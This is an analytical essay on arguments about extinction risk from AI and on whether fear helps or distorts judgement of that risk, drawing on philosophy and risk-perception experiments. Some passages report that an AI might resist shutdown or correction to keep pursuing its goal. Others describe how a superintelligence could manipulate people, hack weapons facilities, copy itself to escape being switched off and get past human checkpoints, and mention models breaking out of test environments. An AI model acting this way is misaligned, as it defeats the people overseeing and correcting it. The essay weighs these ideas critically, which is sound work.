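The last step doesn't follow as it stands. AI could improve with every generation and still stay below human level, just as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on keeps rising but never reaches 1. Alexander grants that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument for placing the ceiling at any particular point, including just below human level. Not knowing where the ceiling is doesn't prove that it is above us, but it weakens the case for being confident that it is below. An AI that has solved Navier–Stokes has already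 passed nearly everyone in one field, so a ceiling below human ability would have to apply to other kinds of thinking.

Alexander then answers the charge that he imagines intelligence as a mysterious fluid. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. Researchers have found a similar structure in rats, and comparisons between animal species also show a general factor, which may depend on little more than the number of neurons. Alexander sees the same pattern in AI. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

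The AI evidence is weaker than the human evidence, because Alexander is comparing models from different generations. Later models generally have more data and computing power, so their scores would rise together even if the abilities had nothing else in common. Comparing models built with similar resources would be a better test. Still, premise one doesn't depend on *g*, because more money and computing power could improve many separate abilities at once and produce a system that is strong in all of them.

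Pinker also argues that even a brilliant AI would have to wait for the results of experiments, and the existence of a general factor doesn't answer this. The delay would depend on how much the AI could infer from published experiments and how many new ones it could run at once. So the objection bears on how quickly AI could become dangerous, and by what routes. It is a much weaker reason to think AI can't become dangerous at all, since humans also have to learn by experiment, and they have built nuclear weapons.

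### An outsider works through the argument

The British mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) describes changing his mind while still unsure what to think in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, published on 16 October. He says that until recently his "anxiety of choice" was climate change. He knew that many very intelligent people were more worried about AI than he was, and that he had thought about it much less than they had.

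He had also been avoiding the subject. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. He compares this avoidance to his refusal, long ago, to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after being told that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian; he never read it and kept eating meat.

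In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that never appeared. He argued mainly that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all, and he doubted that it had any. He now calls his old objections "layer-1" arguments, the ones that come to mind when a person first considers a question. Layer 2 is the common replies, layer 3 is the replies to those, and so on. Gowers is disheartened when climate deniers repeat a layer-1 argument whose reply anybody could find in two seconds, and he came to think he had been doing much the same about AI.

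*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) offers one reply to the argument about wants. It starts from the difficulty of telling an AI exactly what we want, as King Midas found when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then tried to eat. An AI can't achieve any goal if it no longer exists, so whatever goal it ends up with, it has a reason to stay running. It has similar reasons to acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged. It may therefore resist people who notice the mistake and try to switch it off or correct it. None of this requires the AI to feel a desire, just as a chess program takes a queen because doing so helps it win, whether or not it is conscious.

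This answers the objection as Gowers first put it. A harder problem for defenders is that the reasoning assumes a system that pursues some goal persistently across very different situations. A chess program does that within chess. Whether language models do it, or whether companies will train them until they do, is a question about how particular systems behave, which analysing the meaning of "want" can't settle.

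Gowers eventually read Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He finished it within 24 hours, found it better than reviews had led him to expect, and says that his essay repeats many of its arguments. He also joined the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because, he explains, he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He is "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position, but he asks people who dismiss the risk for layer-1 reasons to learn the existing replies to those reasons and respond to them.

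It would be hard to dismiss this as rationalized fear, because he wanted to reach the opposite conclusion. But he did have ties to the community: a friend's new institute prompted him to start, and someone who had already turned to AI safety supplied the book. His essay is better evidence that the common dismissals are weak than that the risk argument is right, and he doesn't claim it shows more.

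### Disbelief has causes too

Gowers stayed sceptical partly because scepticism was comfortable. Defenders of the argument often claim more generally that if critics may explain alarm about AI by its causes, defenders may do the same for the dismissal of that alarm.

Yudkowsky (2008) made the psychological version of this reply long before the current dispute. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* describes people who refuse flood insurance even when it is priced far below its fair value. One researcher he cites concluded in 1962 that people living on flood plains were "prisoners of their experience". They seemed to worry only about losses up to the size of those in floods they remembered. Another study counted reports of deaths in two newspapers and found that people's errors in judging how common various causes of death are correlated with the papers' coverage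 at 0.85 and 0.89. Both findings suggest that people tend to underrate a catastrophe that nobody has experienced and no newspaper has reported.

Yudkowsky also thinks extinction is so much larger than familiar disasters that people switch to a different way of thinking. Someone who would never hurt a child hears about a risk to the whole species and says that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

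These findings don't all favour the defenders. Yudkowsky also covers the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge several events happening together to be more likely than one of them alone. A detailed story such as "AI 2027" can seem more plausible with each added detail, though each detail makes it less probable. Neglecting flood risk is a mistake because floods happen, but failing to insure against alien invasion isn't a bias. The flood studies therefore can't show that disbelief in AI catastrophe is a bias unless there is already some reason to expect the catastrophe.

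Price's example of dismissal is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals on the booster rockets, argued for hours on a conference call that it was too cold to launch. Their managers agreed at first. Then a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and the managers overruled the engineers. The next day the seals failed and seven people died. People on both sides of the call felt strongly, but the safety of the launch depended on how the rubber behaved in the cold. People remember *Challenger* because the engineers were right, and false alarms before successful launches are rarely written up.

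Professional identity is harder to assess. Ng describes himself as strongly in favour of the AI community and of open-source models, and rules to prevent catastrophe might restrict those models. A reader could discount his scepticism for that reason, but that would be treating Ng in a way he declines to treat particular people on the other side.

The evidence about money is more specific. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) examines a burst of attacks on AI safety advocates after Coxon resigned. Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine themes, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". He concluded that much of the campaign came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives. They included Leading the Future, a political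 advocacy group with industry ties, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy.

Johnston selected the accounts because they were promoting this message, so we can't infer from his sample what share of sceptics have a financial interest. Sincere critics would also have posted more in a week when many people were talking about Coxon. Johnston names prominent critics with no known industry ties, and he grants that many well-funded groups are working to spread the message about AI risk.

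Some defenders are as quick as the critics to attribute opposing views to faulty thinking or motives. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, classify sceptical arguments by the type of "mistaken thinking" behind them and hope to reveal the critics' motivations. They later say that they can't in good faith comment on anyone's ulterior motives, but they have already put one group of objections under the heading "Crux of Time Illusion". Their replies on substance are more useful. For instance, they answer the objection that superintelligence is too far away to worry about by saying that safety methods might take even longer to develop.

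The symmetry reply therefore gives defenders less than they sometimes want. It stops a critic from using fear or money as a tie-breaker, because a defender can point to comfort and money on the other side, but it doesn't change the probability of either premise. Price would add that wrongly ignoring a risk of extinction is far worse than wrongly investigating one. That may be a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't make AI any more likely to kill people.

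### One counter-argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues assess three popular objections to the risk argument without considering motives. They write each objection as a list of premises and a conclusion, then ask whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows.

The first objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Even if it does, both premises of the risk argument could still be true. Researchers can also test whether it does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 participants saw headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. The review *Anthropomorphism in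 the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly notes that this leaves open what happens to funding, regulation and institutional agendas, which could shift even if individual readers' concerns don't.

Another objection is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, so we should work on those failings instead of on takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every careless decision counts as a human failing, then almost any route to disaster involves one, and the advice becomes empty. Working out which failings matter might require studying the takeover scenarios themselves.

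The remaining objection deals directly with whether powerful AI would destroy humanity. Pinker once put it in three words: "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, and in outline it runs:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after development had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building the AI at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
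3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. Therefore people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

The conclusion is about what people *can* do, but the risk argument is about what will happen. Drivers heading for a wall can brake, but some still hit it. The list counts against the risk argument only with the further premise that people probably will intervene successfully at some checkpoint.

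Swoboda and colleagues concentrate on the third premise. They think it fails for every checkpoint after someone has built a superintelligence, which they define as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains. Such a system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons facilities, and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to switch it off.

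This is less decisive than it looks, because the definition already assumes much of the conclusion. Anyone who accepts that a system is far better than humans at persuasion and hacking has nearly accepted that it can get past human guards. Pinker doesn't accept that such a system is coming, so the disagreement about checkpoints is again a disagreement about intelligence. Some checkpoints are also harder to pass than others. Models have already broken out of test environments, which gives the hacking scenario some support. Running power stations and chip factories without human workers is much harder, and some critics expect an AI to keep humans alive for as long as it needs them for that work. But an AI could wait while companies automated those jobs for their own reasons.

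The remaining checkpoint comes before anyone builds a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues find it more promising, but say that it works only if people can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and can agree to stop. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. The laboratories' response to that letter is weaker evidence now, since Amodei, Altman and Musk have called for a slowdown and, as Johnston reports, more than 1,000 laboratory employees endorsed the idea of pacing development in July 2026. But endorsing a slowdown is easier than carrying one out. Someone who offers "don't build one" as a reason for calm still has to show that the companies now building more powerful systems will stop in time.

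## The case that fear can be part of sound judgement

Some philosophers think a person can be frightened and rational at once, and that someone who feels nothing at the thought of a catastrophe may have failed to understand it. Most of them developed this view while thinking about pollution, nuclear power and similar dangers, well before the current dispute over AI. They reject a picture that *Uncertainty Risk and Moral Emotions*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes as common, in which reason gives people objective information and emotion gives them survival mechanisms but no reliable knowledge. Both sides of the AI dispute also treat fear as an obstacle to reasoning. Critics blame it for the alarm about AI, and defenders ask readers to ignore it and look at the premises.

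### Jonas's heuristic of fear

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher whose work influenced the German Green movement, published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979. He argued that technology had given people the power to harm generations far in the future, but that they still felt concern only for the people around them. A parent fears for a child near a busy road without trying to, while hardly anyone fears for a stranger who will be born in 2300. Jonas concluded that people have a duty to imagine such distant harms deliberately, until they feel some fear of them.

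Jonas called this a "heuristic of fear". Ferguson (2025) notes in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* that "heuristic" comes from the Greek for discovering something. Fear helps people discover how much they value a thing, which they often notice only when they imagine losing it. Gowers similarly saw what was at stake when he imagined facing his grandson, but this couldn't show him how likely the danger was. Jonas accepted this limit. He called fear "an extremely useful first word" but not the last, and warned that what people fear most isn't always what most deserves fear.

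A duty to feel something is odd, because people can't become afraid at will. Ferguson therefore reads Jonas as demanding an exercise of imagination, which people can control to some extent. A driver approaching a junction where she once nearly crashed can call the near miss to mind and slow down. Ferguson finds support in Aristotle, who thought that fear makes people deliberate. But Aristotle also compared people in the grip of strong emotion to servants who run off before hearing a whole order and then get it wrong.

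Jonas also held that when forecasts conflict, people should listen to the ones that warn of catastrophe. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, traces this rule to the effects of modern technology, which reach further than anyone can predict and are often irreversible. People who reject a technology because of a mistaken forecast can usually adopt it later, but those who accept one by mistake may be unable to undo the harm. Someone can follow this rule for action without thinking the bad forecast is more probable, since in Guillaume's reading the worst case only has to be possible.

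*Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Jonas as saying that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", and that it would therefore be unjust to mock the alarmists if things turned out well. This is a fair defence of the programmers who warned about the Year-2000 bug and then repaired it, but it shouldn't protect someone whose warning everybody ignored if the disaster still didn't happen.

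### What a cost-benefit sum leaves out

In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, Sabine Roeser, a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, argues that fear, sympathy and compassion help people notice whether a risk is fair and whether it respects their autonomy, considerations that conventional risk assessment tends to overlook.

Suppose a company can build a chemical plant at either of two sites, and expects one death whichever it chooses. At one site, the danger falls on well-paid staff who know about it and accept it. At the other, it falls on a poor village downstream that nobody consulted. The sites are equal if we count only expected deaths, but someone who feels indignant on the villagers' behalf has noticed a real difference between them.

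If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, almost none of the eight billion people exposed to that risk have agreed to it. The comparison with a dangerous aircraft understates the problem, because passengers can refuse to board. A person could think AI's expected benefits exceed its expected losses and still object to the lack of consent. An analyst can add consent to the calculation once somebody has pointed it out, so Roeser's view is most convincing as an account of how people notice what matters. Indignation doesn't make the 10% estimate more accurate, though, and the objection is much weaker if the true figure is one in a billion.

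Kahan (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, contrasts two explanations of why feelings so strongly influence judgements of risk. The first is that emotion distorts judgement. People lack the time and information to work out a risk, so they rely on gut reactions, which lead to errors such as probability neglect (reacting to how bad an outcome is while paying little attention to how likely it is). The usual remedy is to leave decisions to experts whom politicians can't easily overrule. Kahan, a law professor at Yale, prefers the second explanation, that emotion is an evaluation which helps people perceive how a danger, or a law against it, bears on the values they live by.

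He describes how Americans respond to news of a school shooting. Some focus on the dead children and worry more about guns. Others focus on staff who couldn't stop the killer because the law barred them from bringing guns to work, and worry more about gun control. If vivid news simply inflated people's sense of danger, it should shift both groups' worries in the same direction.

Kahan and four colleagues tested the two explanations by asking people about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. About 80% had heard little or nothing about it, yet close to 90% had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. The researchers also measured affect, the quick feeling of good or bad that comes with thinking of something. Affect mattered more among people who already knew something about nanotechnology and among those who received information before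 giving their views. If affect were a substitute for information, it should have mattered less to people who knew more.

Kahan says the study is "definitely not" conclusive. Informed people may have judged the technology first and formed feelings to match, although he cites other research in which the feelings came first. Even if he is right, his account makes fear a worse guide to the odds, because he thinks people's stances on risk follow what an activity means to them, which is unlikely to vary systematically with how dangerous it is. Wennerberg mentions Gregory Conti, a conservative writer who wants to shut AI down, and compares the result to the way people treat human cloning, as something we simply don't do. That view about how to live could be right even if AI had no chance of killing anyone, so it is not evidence for the risk argument.

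Kahan also thinks feelings are open to criticism. Some patients calmly accept the larger risks of surgery but are afraid of catching HIV from an infected surgeon. Their fear may express disapproval of the people they associate with AIDS. If so, the right response is to challenge the value behind it.

### When fear is fitting

Philosophers of emotion standardly call an emotion fitting if its object really is the way the emotion presents it. Fear presents its object as dangerous, which *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (Blatter, 2025) explains as likely to cause harm or damage. A child's fear of monsters under the bed is unfitting because there are no monsters. The amount of fear can also be wrong, as when someone feels only slightly uneasy about a tiger in the kitchen.

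A danger can be likely enough to fear without being more likely than not. A revolver with one bullet in its six chambers has about a 17% chance of firing if someone spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger, and fear of it is plainly fitting. Fear of AI would be fitting too if Hubinger's figure of 10% or more is about right.

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson separate the question of whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is useful or admirable. Ferguson gives the example of a scuba diver in trouble, whose panic may make her want to get out but also makes it harder to reach the surface safely. The danger is real even if panic doesn't help her. Admirable people also don't fear everything that is dangerous, according to a review of D'Arms and Jacobson's later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the "moralistic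 fallacy" to infer that an emotion misrepresents its object because it would be wrong to feel it. Yao explains that it is the same error to infer that an emotion is accurate because it is morally appropriate.

People make similar mistakes about AI. If talk of extinction drives young people to despair, that may be a good reason to talk about it differently, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. Nor does a researcher's courage in speaking up show that AI is dangerous. Whether fear of AI is fitting depends on whether AI will become extremely powerful and what it would then do, and both are in dispute. Lemire was right that fear is not an argument, and a lack of fear isn't one either. A defender therefore can't appeal to fear to settle the dispute, and a critic can't call the fear irrational without first showing that the danger is small.

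Some philosophers think fear can detect danger in roughly the way that sight detects colour. An experienced climber may feel uneasy about a rope before she can say what is wrong with it, and her partner would be wise to listen, because she has handled hundreds of ropes and learned which ones failed. Nobody has had that kind of practice with superintelligence, so a researcher's unease about it deserves much less weight unless the researcher can point to something that caused it.

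### When every option has a bad forecast

Jonas's rule of giving priority to bad forecasts has a serious problem, because it can rule out every option. Suppose a government must decide whether to let companies build superintelligence. One forecast is that the AI will kill everyone. Another is that, without the AI, an engineered virus will kill everyone because nobody will develop a vaccine in time. Under the rule, the government should neither allow the AI nor forbid it. If a mere possibility is enough, someone can imagine a catastrophe for any option, including doing nothing. Precautionary rules in general have this problem.

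Jonas's best answer is that his rule, which says nobody may stake the existence of humanity on a bet, was aimed mainly at bets meant to improve people's lives. The rule clearly forbids a company from building superintelligence to make everyone richer, because the company would risk humanity's existence for something humanity can survive without. A government that bans superintelligence gives up those riches and leaves people with the dangers they already faced.

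Jonas's rule gives no clear answer when both options are meant to prevent a catastrophe, as with the virus, or with a company that says it must build superintelligence before a more reckless rival does. To choose, the government would have to ask which disaster is more probable and how much each policy would reduce the risk, but the rule was supposed to work without those probabilities. It also gives companies an incentive to present risky projects as ways to prevent a catastrophe.

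Ferguson raises a different worry, that people who deliberately cultivate fear may end up in despair or denial, and that Jonas says little about how to prevent this. Jonas's view also carries a political danger. He was willing to accept a temporary loss of freedom if survival required it, and critics accused him of being open to dictatorship. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, replies that Jonas's remarks about tyranny were themselves meant to frighten people into changing while they still had a choice. This reading makes Jonas less authoritarian but also less reliable as a forecaster, and people have good reason to discount forecasts they know were chosen for their effect.

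### Too calm to mean it

In 2026 defenders also faced the opposite complaint, that they were too calm to believe what they were saying. Wennerberg found Hubinger's and Shlegeris's warnings strangely flat. He reports that Joe Bernstein of *The New York Times* asked about the "theory of mind" behind thinking that an AI apocalypse is imminent and responding with a long, carefully worded tweet.

Wennerberg presumes the researchers are sincere and suggests they have trained themselves to stay calm. Wennerberg thinks most people would be out of their minds with fear if they believed there was a 10–50% chance of extinction next year. Members of the protest group Stop AI, whose sincerity nobody doubts, behave more like this. Some have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and some lived in homeless shelters when they moved to Oakland to join the campaign.

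If readers take alarm as a sign of irrationality and calm as a sign of insincerity, defenders have no acceptable way to speak. Surgeons and pilots stay calm in emergencies, and we are glad they do. But Jonas's account suggests a less flattering explanation for the researchers' calm. People can sincerely accept that a remote disaster would be terrible without feeling it, so the researchers may believe their figures without fully taking in what the figures mean. Wennerberg guesses that they are hiding, even from themselves, a certain pleasure in the apocalypse and in the glory of fighting it, but offers no evidence for this beyond the tone of their writing.

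People also ask why anyone who believes the warnings still saves for retirement. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) put the question in its headline. Suppose a worker can spend €100 today or put it into a pension that will be worth €300 when she retires. A 10% chance that everyone dies first lowers the expected payment to €270, which is still a good return. At 50% it is €150. At Yudkowsky's figure of more than 95%, it is less than €15, and saving makes little sense. Having a pension is therefore some evidence that a person who claims 95% doesn't believe it, but almost no evidence that a person who claims 10% doesn't. Many 40-year-olds already have roughly a one-in-ten chance of dying before 65, and few people think it is foolish for them to save.

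Conduct is better evidence of belief when it requires sacrifice and would be surprising from someone who didn't hold the belief. Kokotajlo's willingness to risk $2 million is stronger evidence of his sincerity than his tweets are. Failing to act is harder to interpret. Many smokers keep smoking though they know it kills, and many people who fear extinction can't think of anything useful to do about it. Hubinger's job is ambiguous too, since a person might work on safety at Anthropic to reduce the risk, or because the work is interesting and well paid, or both. None of this is evidence about whether the belief is true.

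### The mood of a period

How frightening a warning sounds also depends on when people hear it. Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, uses "existential mood" to mean a public mood that rests on assumed answers to questions about extinction, such as whether it is possible, how probable it is, whether it could happen soon and what might cause it. People usually absorb these answers from the culture around them rather than work them out for themselves, so a new warning seems plausible or absurd before they have examined it.

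According to Torres, almost everyone in the West once believed humanity was indestructible. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes thought humans would disappear but return as the cosmos went through its cycles. Christianity then made even a temporary disappearance nearly unthinkable, because human extinction had no place in God's plan. This changed in the 19th century, as religious belief declined. Byron imagined a world without people in his 1816 poem *Darkness*, and in the early 1850s physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics, which implied that the Earth would one day become uninhabitable. Torres finds a sense of inevitable doom in writers of the following decades, including H. G. Wells and Bertrand Russell.

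This history should worry both critics and defenders of the risk argument. For centuries people felt safe from extinction for reasons unrelated to the actual risk, since an asteroid could have killed them whatever they believed. The fact that a disaster seems absurd is therefore poor evidence that it can't happen. The gloom that followed the second law of thermodynamics had better grounds, because it came partly from a discovery, but that discovery concerned the very distant future and gave no reason to expect the end soon. The mood of 2026 also has mixed origins, since AI systems have become much more capable and warnings like Coxon's have reached far more people. Someone who found the risk argument silly in 2023 and finds it plausible now could ask which of those changes persuaded them.

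## What experiments show about feeling and judgements of rare disasters

Critics of the argument for existential risk from AI say fear makes people overrate the danger, while defenders reply that people underrate disasters nobody has lived through. Psychologists have found evidence of both tendencies, mostly in experiments on nuclear power, electric shocks and small sums of money. Experiments on AI are newer, and few measure how likely people think extinction is.

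### How a general feeling shapes judgements of risk

In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues describe two ways people understand risk. One is analytic and uses rules such as probability theory and formal logic. The other is quick, mostly automatic and relies on feeling.

Judging by feeling seems to explain an oddity in how people rate technologies. Useful things are often dangerous, since people tend to ban or give up anything that is both dangerous and useless. Yet people usually consider the most beneficial technologies the safest. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing from their overall feeling about it. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic.

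In one experiment, 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars, pesticides and solar power. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest took as long as they liked. If people fall back on feeling when they are rushed, the link between high benefit and low risk should be stronger under time pressure. It was only slightly stronger. The average student's correlation between risk and benefit was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, where −1 would mean that the two ratings moved in perfect opposition. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in twenty even if hurrying made no difference.

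Finucane and colleagues' other experiment is better evidence about causes. They gave 213 students at the University of Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, each covering only risks or only benefits. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text hadn't mentioned any. But when a text changed the rating it was meant to change in a given student, that student's other rating moved as predicted only 45% of the time. It stayed the same 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

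This experiment has held up fairly well. Efendić and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated it with much larger samples. People again tended to see riskier technologies as less beneficial, but telling them a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier.

The affect heuristic predicts that people who dislike AI, perhaps because it threatens their jobs, will overrate the chance that it kills everyone, and that people who enjoy using it will underrate that chance. It therefore doesn't show that people in general exaggerate the risk. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a representative online sample of Americans whose attitudes to AI's effect on their own lives and on society were generally positive. The heuristic should have lowered most of these people's estimates of the danger.

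Dread is a more specific feeling, and it does raise judgements of risk. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated many hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly they were. Two broad factors, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for much of the variation. Hazards scored high on dread if they seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary, and high on unfamiliarity if they seemed new, invisible or slow to take effect. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts on risk ranked it twentieth.

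An AI that nobody can control would score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, so we should expect the public to rate it as riskier than its record of deaths would suggest. The ratings of Slovic's experts largely followed annual deaths, but these are a poor standard here because they are zero for any hazard that would kill everyone the first time it struck. People may be right to worry more about a danger because nobody could control it.

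### When the odds stop mattering

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. These were the median prices:

| What people paid to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

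The chance of a loss is 99 times higher in the right-hand column. At the higher chance, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid the cash loss, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, then by expected value avoiding a 1% chance of one is worth about ten cents, but people offered roughly 70 times that.

Rottenstreich and Hsee argue that when an outcome stirs strong feelings, people react sharply to the difference between no chance and some chance, but much less to changes between intermediate probabilities. Someone who imagines an electric shock imagines the same pain whether the chance of it is 1% or 99%. This is called probability neglect, and it may explain why many Americans gave up flying and bought gas masks and radiation detectors during the terrorism scares of 2001.

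A person who accepts that AI might kill everyone could likewise feel much the same whether the chance was 1% or 50%. They would probably overreact if it was 1%, but they might underreact if it was 50%, just as people who would pay $7 to avoid a small chance of a shock would pay only $10 to avoid an almost certain one.

Probability neglect concerns what people do about a danger more than what they believe about it. Everyone who offered $7 knew that the chance of a shock was 1%, because the experimenters had told them. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue that what people feel when they make a decision can differ from their own estimate of the odds, and that the feeling often determines what they do. The shock experiment is decent support for the charge that frightened people demand a response out of proportion to the odds, but it is not evidence that fear raises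 anyone's p(doom).

Strong feeling may not have caused even the odd prices. Avoiding a 99% chance of losing $20 is clearly worth nearly $20, but a shock has no obvious price, so people may have been guessing. The shocks were also imaginary. In *A shocking experiment*, volunteers chose between gambles that could end in real, painful shocks. They gave small probabilities too much weight, but to about the same degree as people in earlier studies who stood to lose money. Overweighting small chances may be a general habit that has little to do with dread.

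### Experience and description

People don't always give rare events too much weight. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig et al., 2004) compared two ways of learning about a gamble. Half of the 100 students read a description of the odds. The others pressed buttons on a screen as many times as they liked to see what each option produced, then made one choice that counted.

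One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who had read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had learned by trying the options, although the gamble lost slightly more on average.

The students typically tried the buttons about 15 times in all. Someone who tries a gamble of this kind seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the large loss. So part of the explanation is bad luck in sampling, which needn't involve feeling. Many of the students treated the rare loss as unlikely because they had seen it rarely or never.

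When nobody has experienced a disaster, people's estimates of its risk can be pushed up or down. Suppose a woman has used a chatbot every day for three years. Her thousand or so safe days all involved systems too weak to kill everyone, but they may still lead her to think that the next system will be safe. Then she reads "AI 2027", which gives the disaster a date, a method and a plot. Her experience lowers her estimate and the description raises it, and we can't tell from Hertwig's results which effect will be stronger.

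Hertwig and colleagues knew the true odds of their gambles, so they could tell when people gave a rare loss too much or too little weight. Because nobody knows the true odds of an AI catastrophe, an experimenter can show that a vivid story raises people's estimates, but not whether the higher estimates are more accurate.

### How bad extinction seems

People may also underrate a disaster because they fail to take in its size. In the early 1990s the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked different groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average offers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. A common explanation is that people picture a single oil-soaked bird and base their offer on how they feel about it.

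In a well-known related experiment from 2007, people gave more when they read about one named child than when they read statistics about millions of people in need. When Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people, they found no such difference (*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, 2023).

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people think human extinction is uniquely bad. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most put them in that order from best to worst. They were then asked which difference in badness was greater, the one between no deaths and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Separate groups read several other versions of the story. The table gives the share who thought the second difference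 was greater, which would make extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the story | British sample | American sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and much happier future | 77% | 67% |

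Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences, and the big effect of a short reminder supports this. But the usual answer isn't an arithmetic mistake like the one about the birds, because going from no deaths to 80% kills four times as many people as going from 80% to 100%. Someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore say that the first 80% matters more. Defenders who think extinction is far worse than any other disaster rely partly on a view about the value of future generations, which their audience may not share. But some might come to share it on reflection, since participants who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

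The public still considers extinction possible. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people to estimate the chance of extinction from any cause within about a century. The median answer was 5% among 185 Americans and 15% among 143 people in China. The median American said the chance would have to reach 30% before prevention should be society's very highest priority. People's stated priorities depended heavily on the question. Asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. When another group ranked eight issues, extinction came below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

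To try to change people's minds, Coleman and colleagues then asked half of a sample of 1,000 Americans to think first about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This cut the median probability at which people would make extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, so people respond to scale when they see a smaller disaster next to a larger one. But extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the loss of the city. The exercise also had no effect on how people ranked extinction against health care or education.

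In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value. The lesson didn't lead people to give extinction a higher priority, although Coleman and colleagues had expected it to. Those who took it gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction, compared with 12% among those who didn't. A critic could fairly take this as a sign that casual estimates of extinction are inflated and shrink when people start to calculate. But one of the lesson's exercises was about an unlikely volcanic eruption, and that example might also have lowered the estimates.

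### What messages about AI do to people

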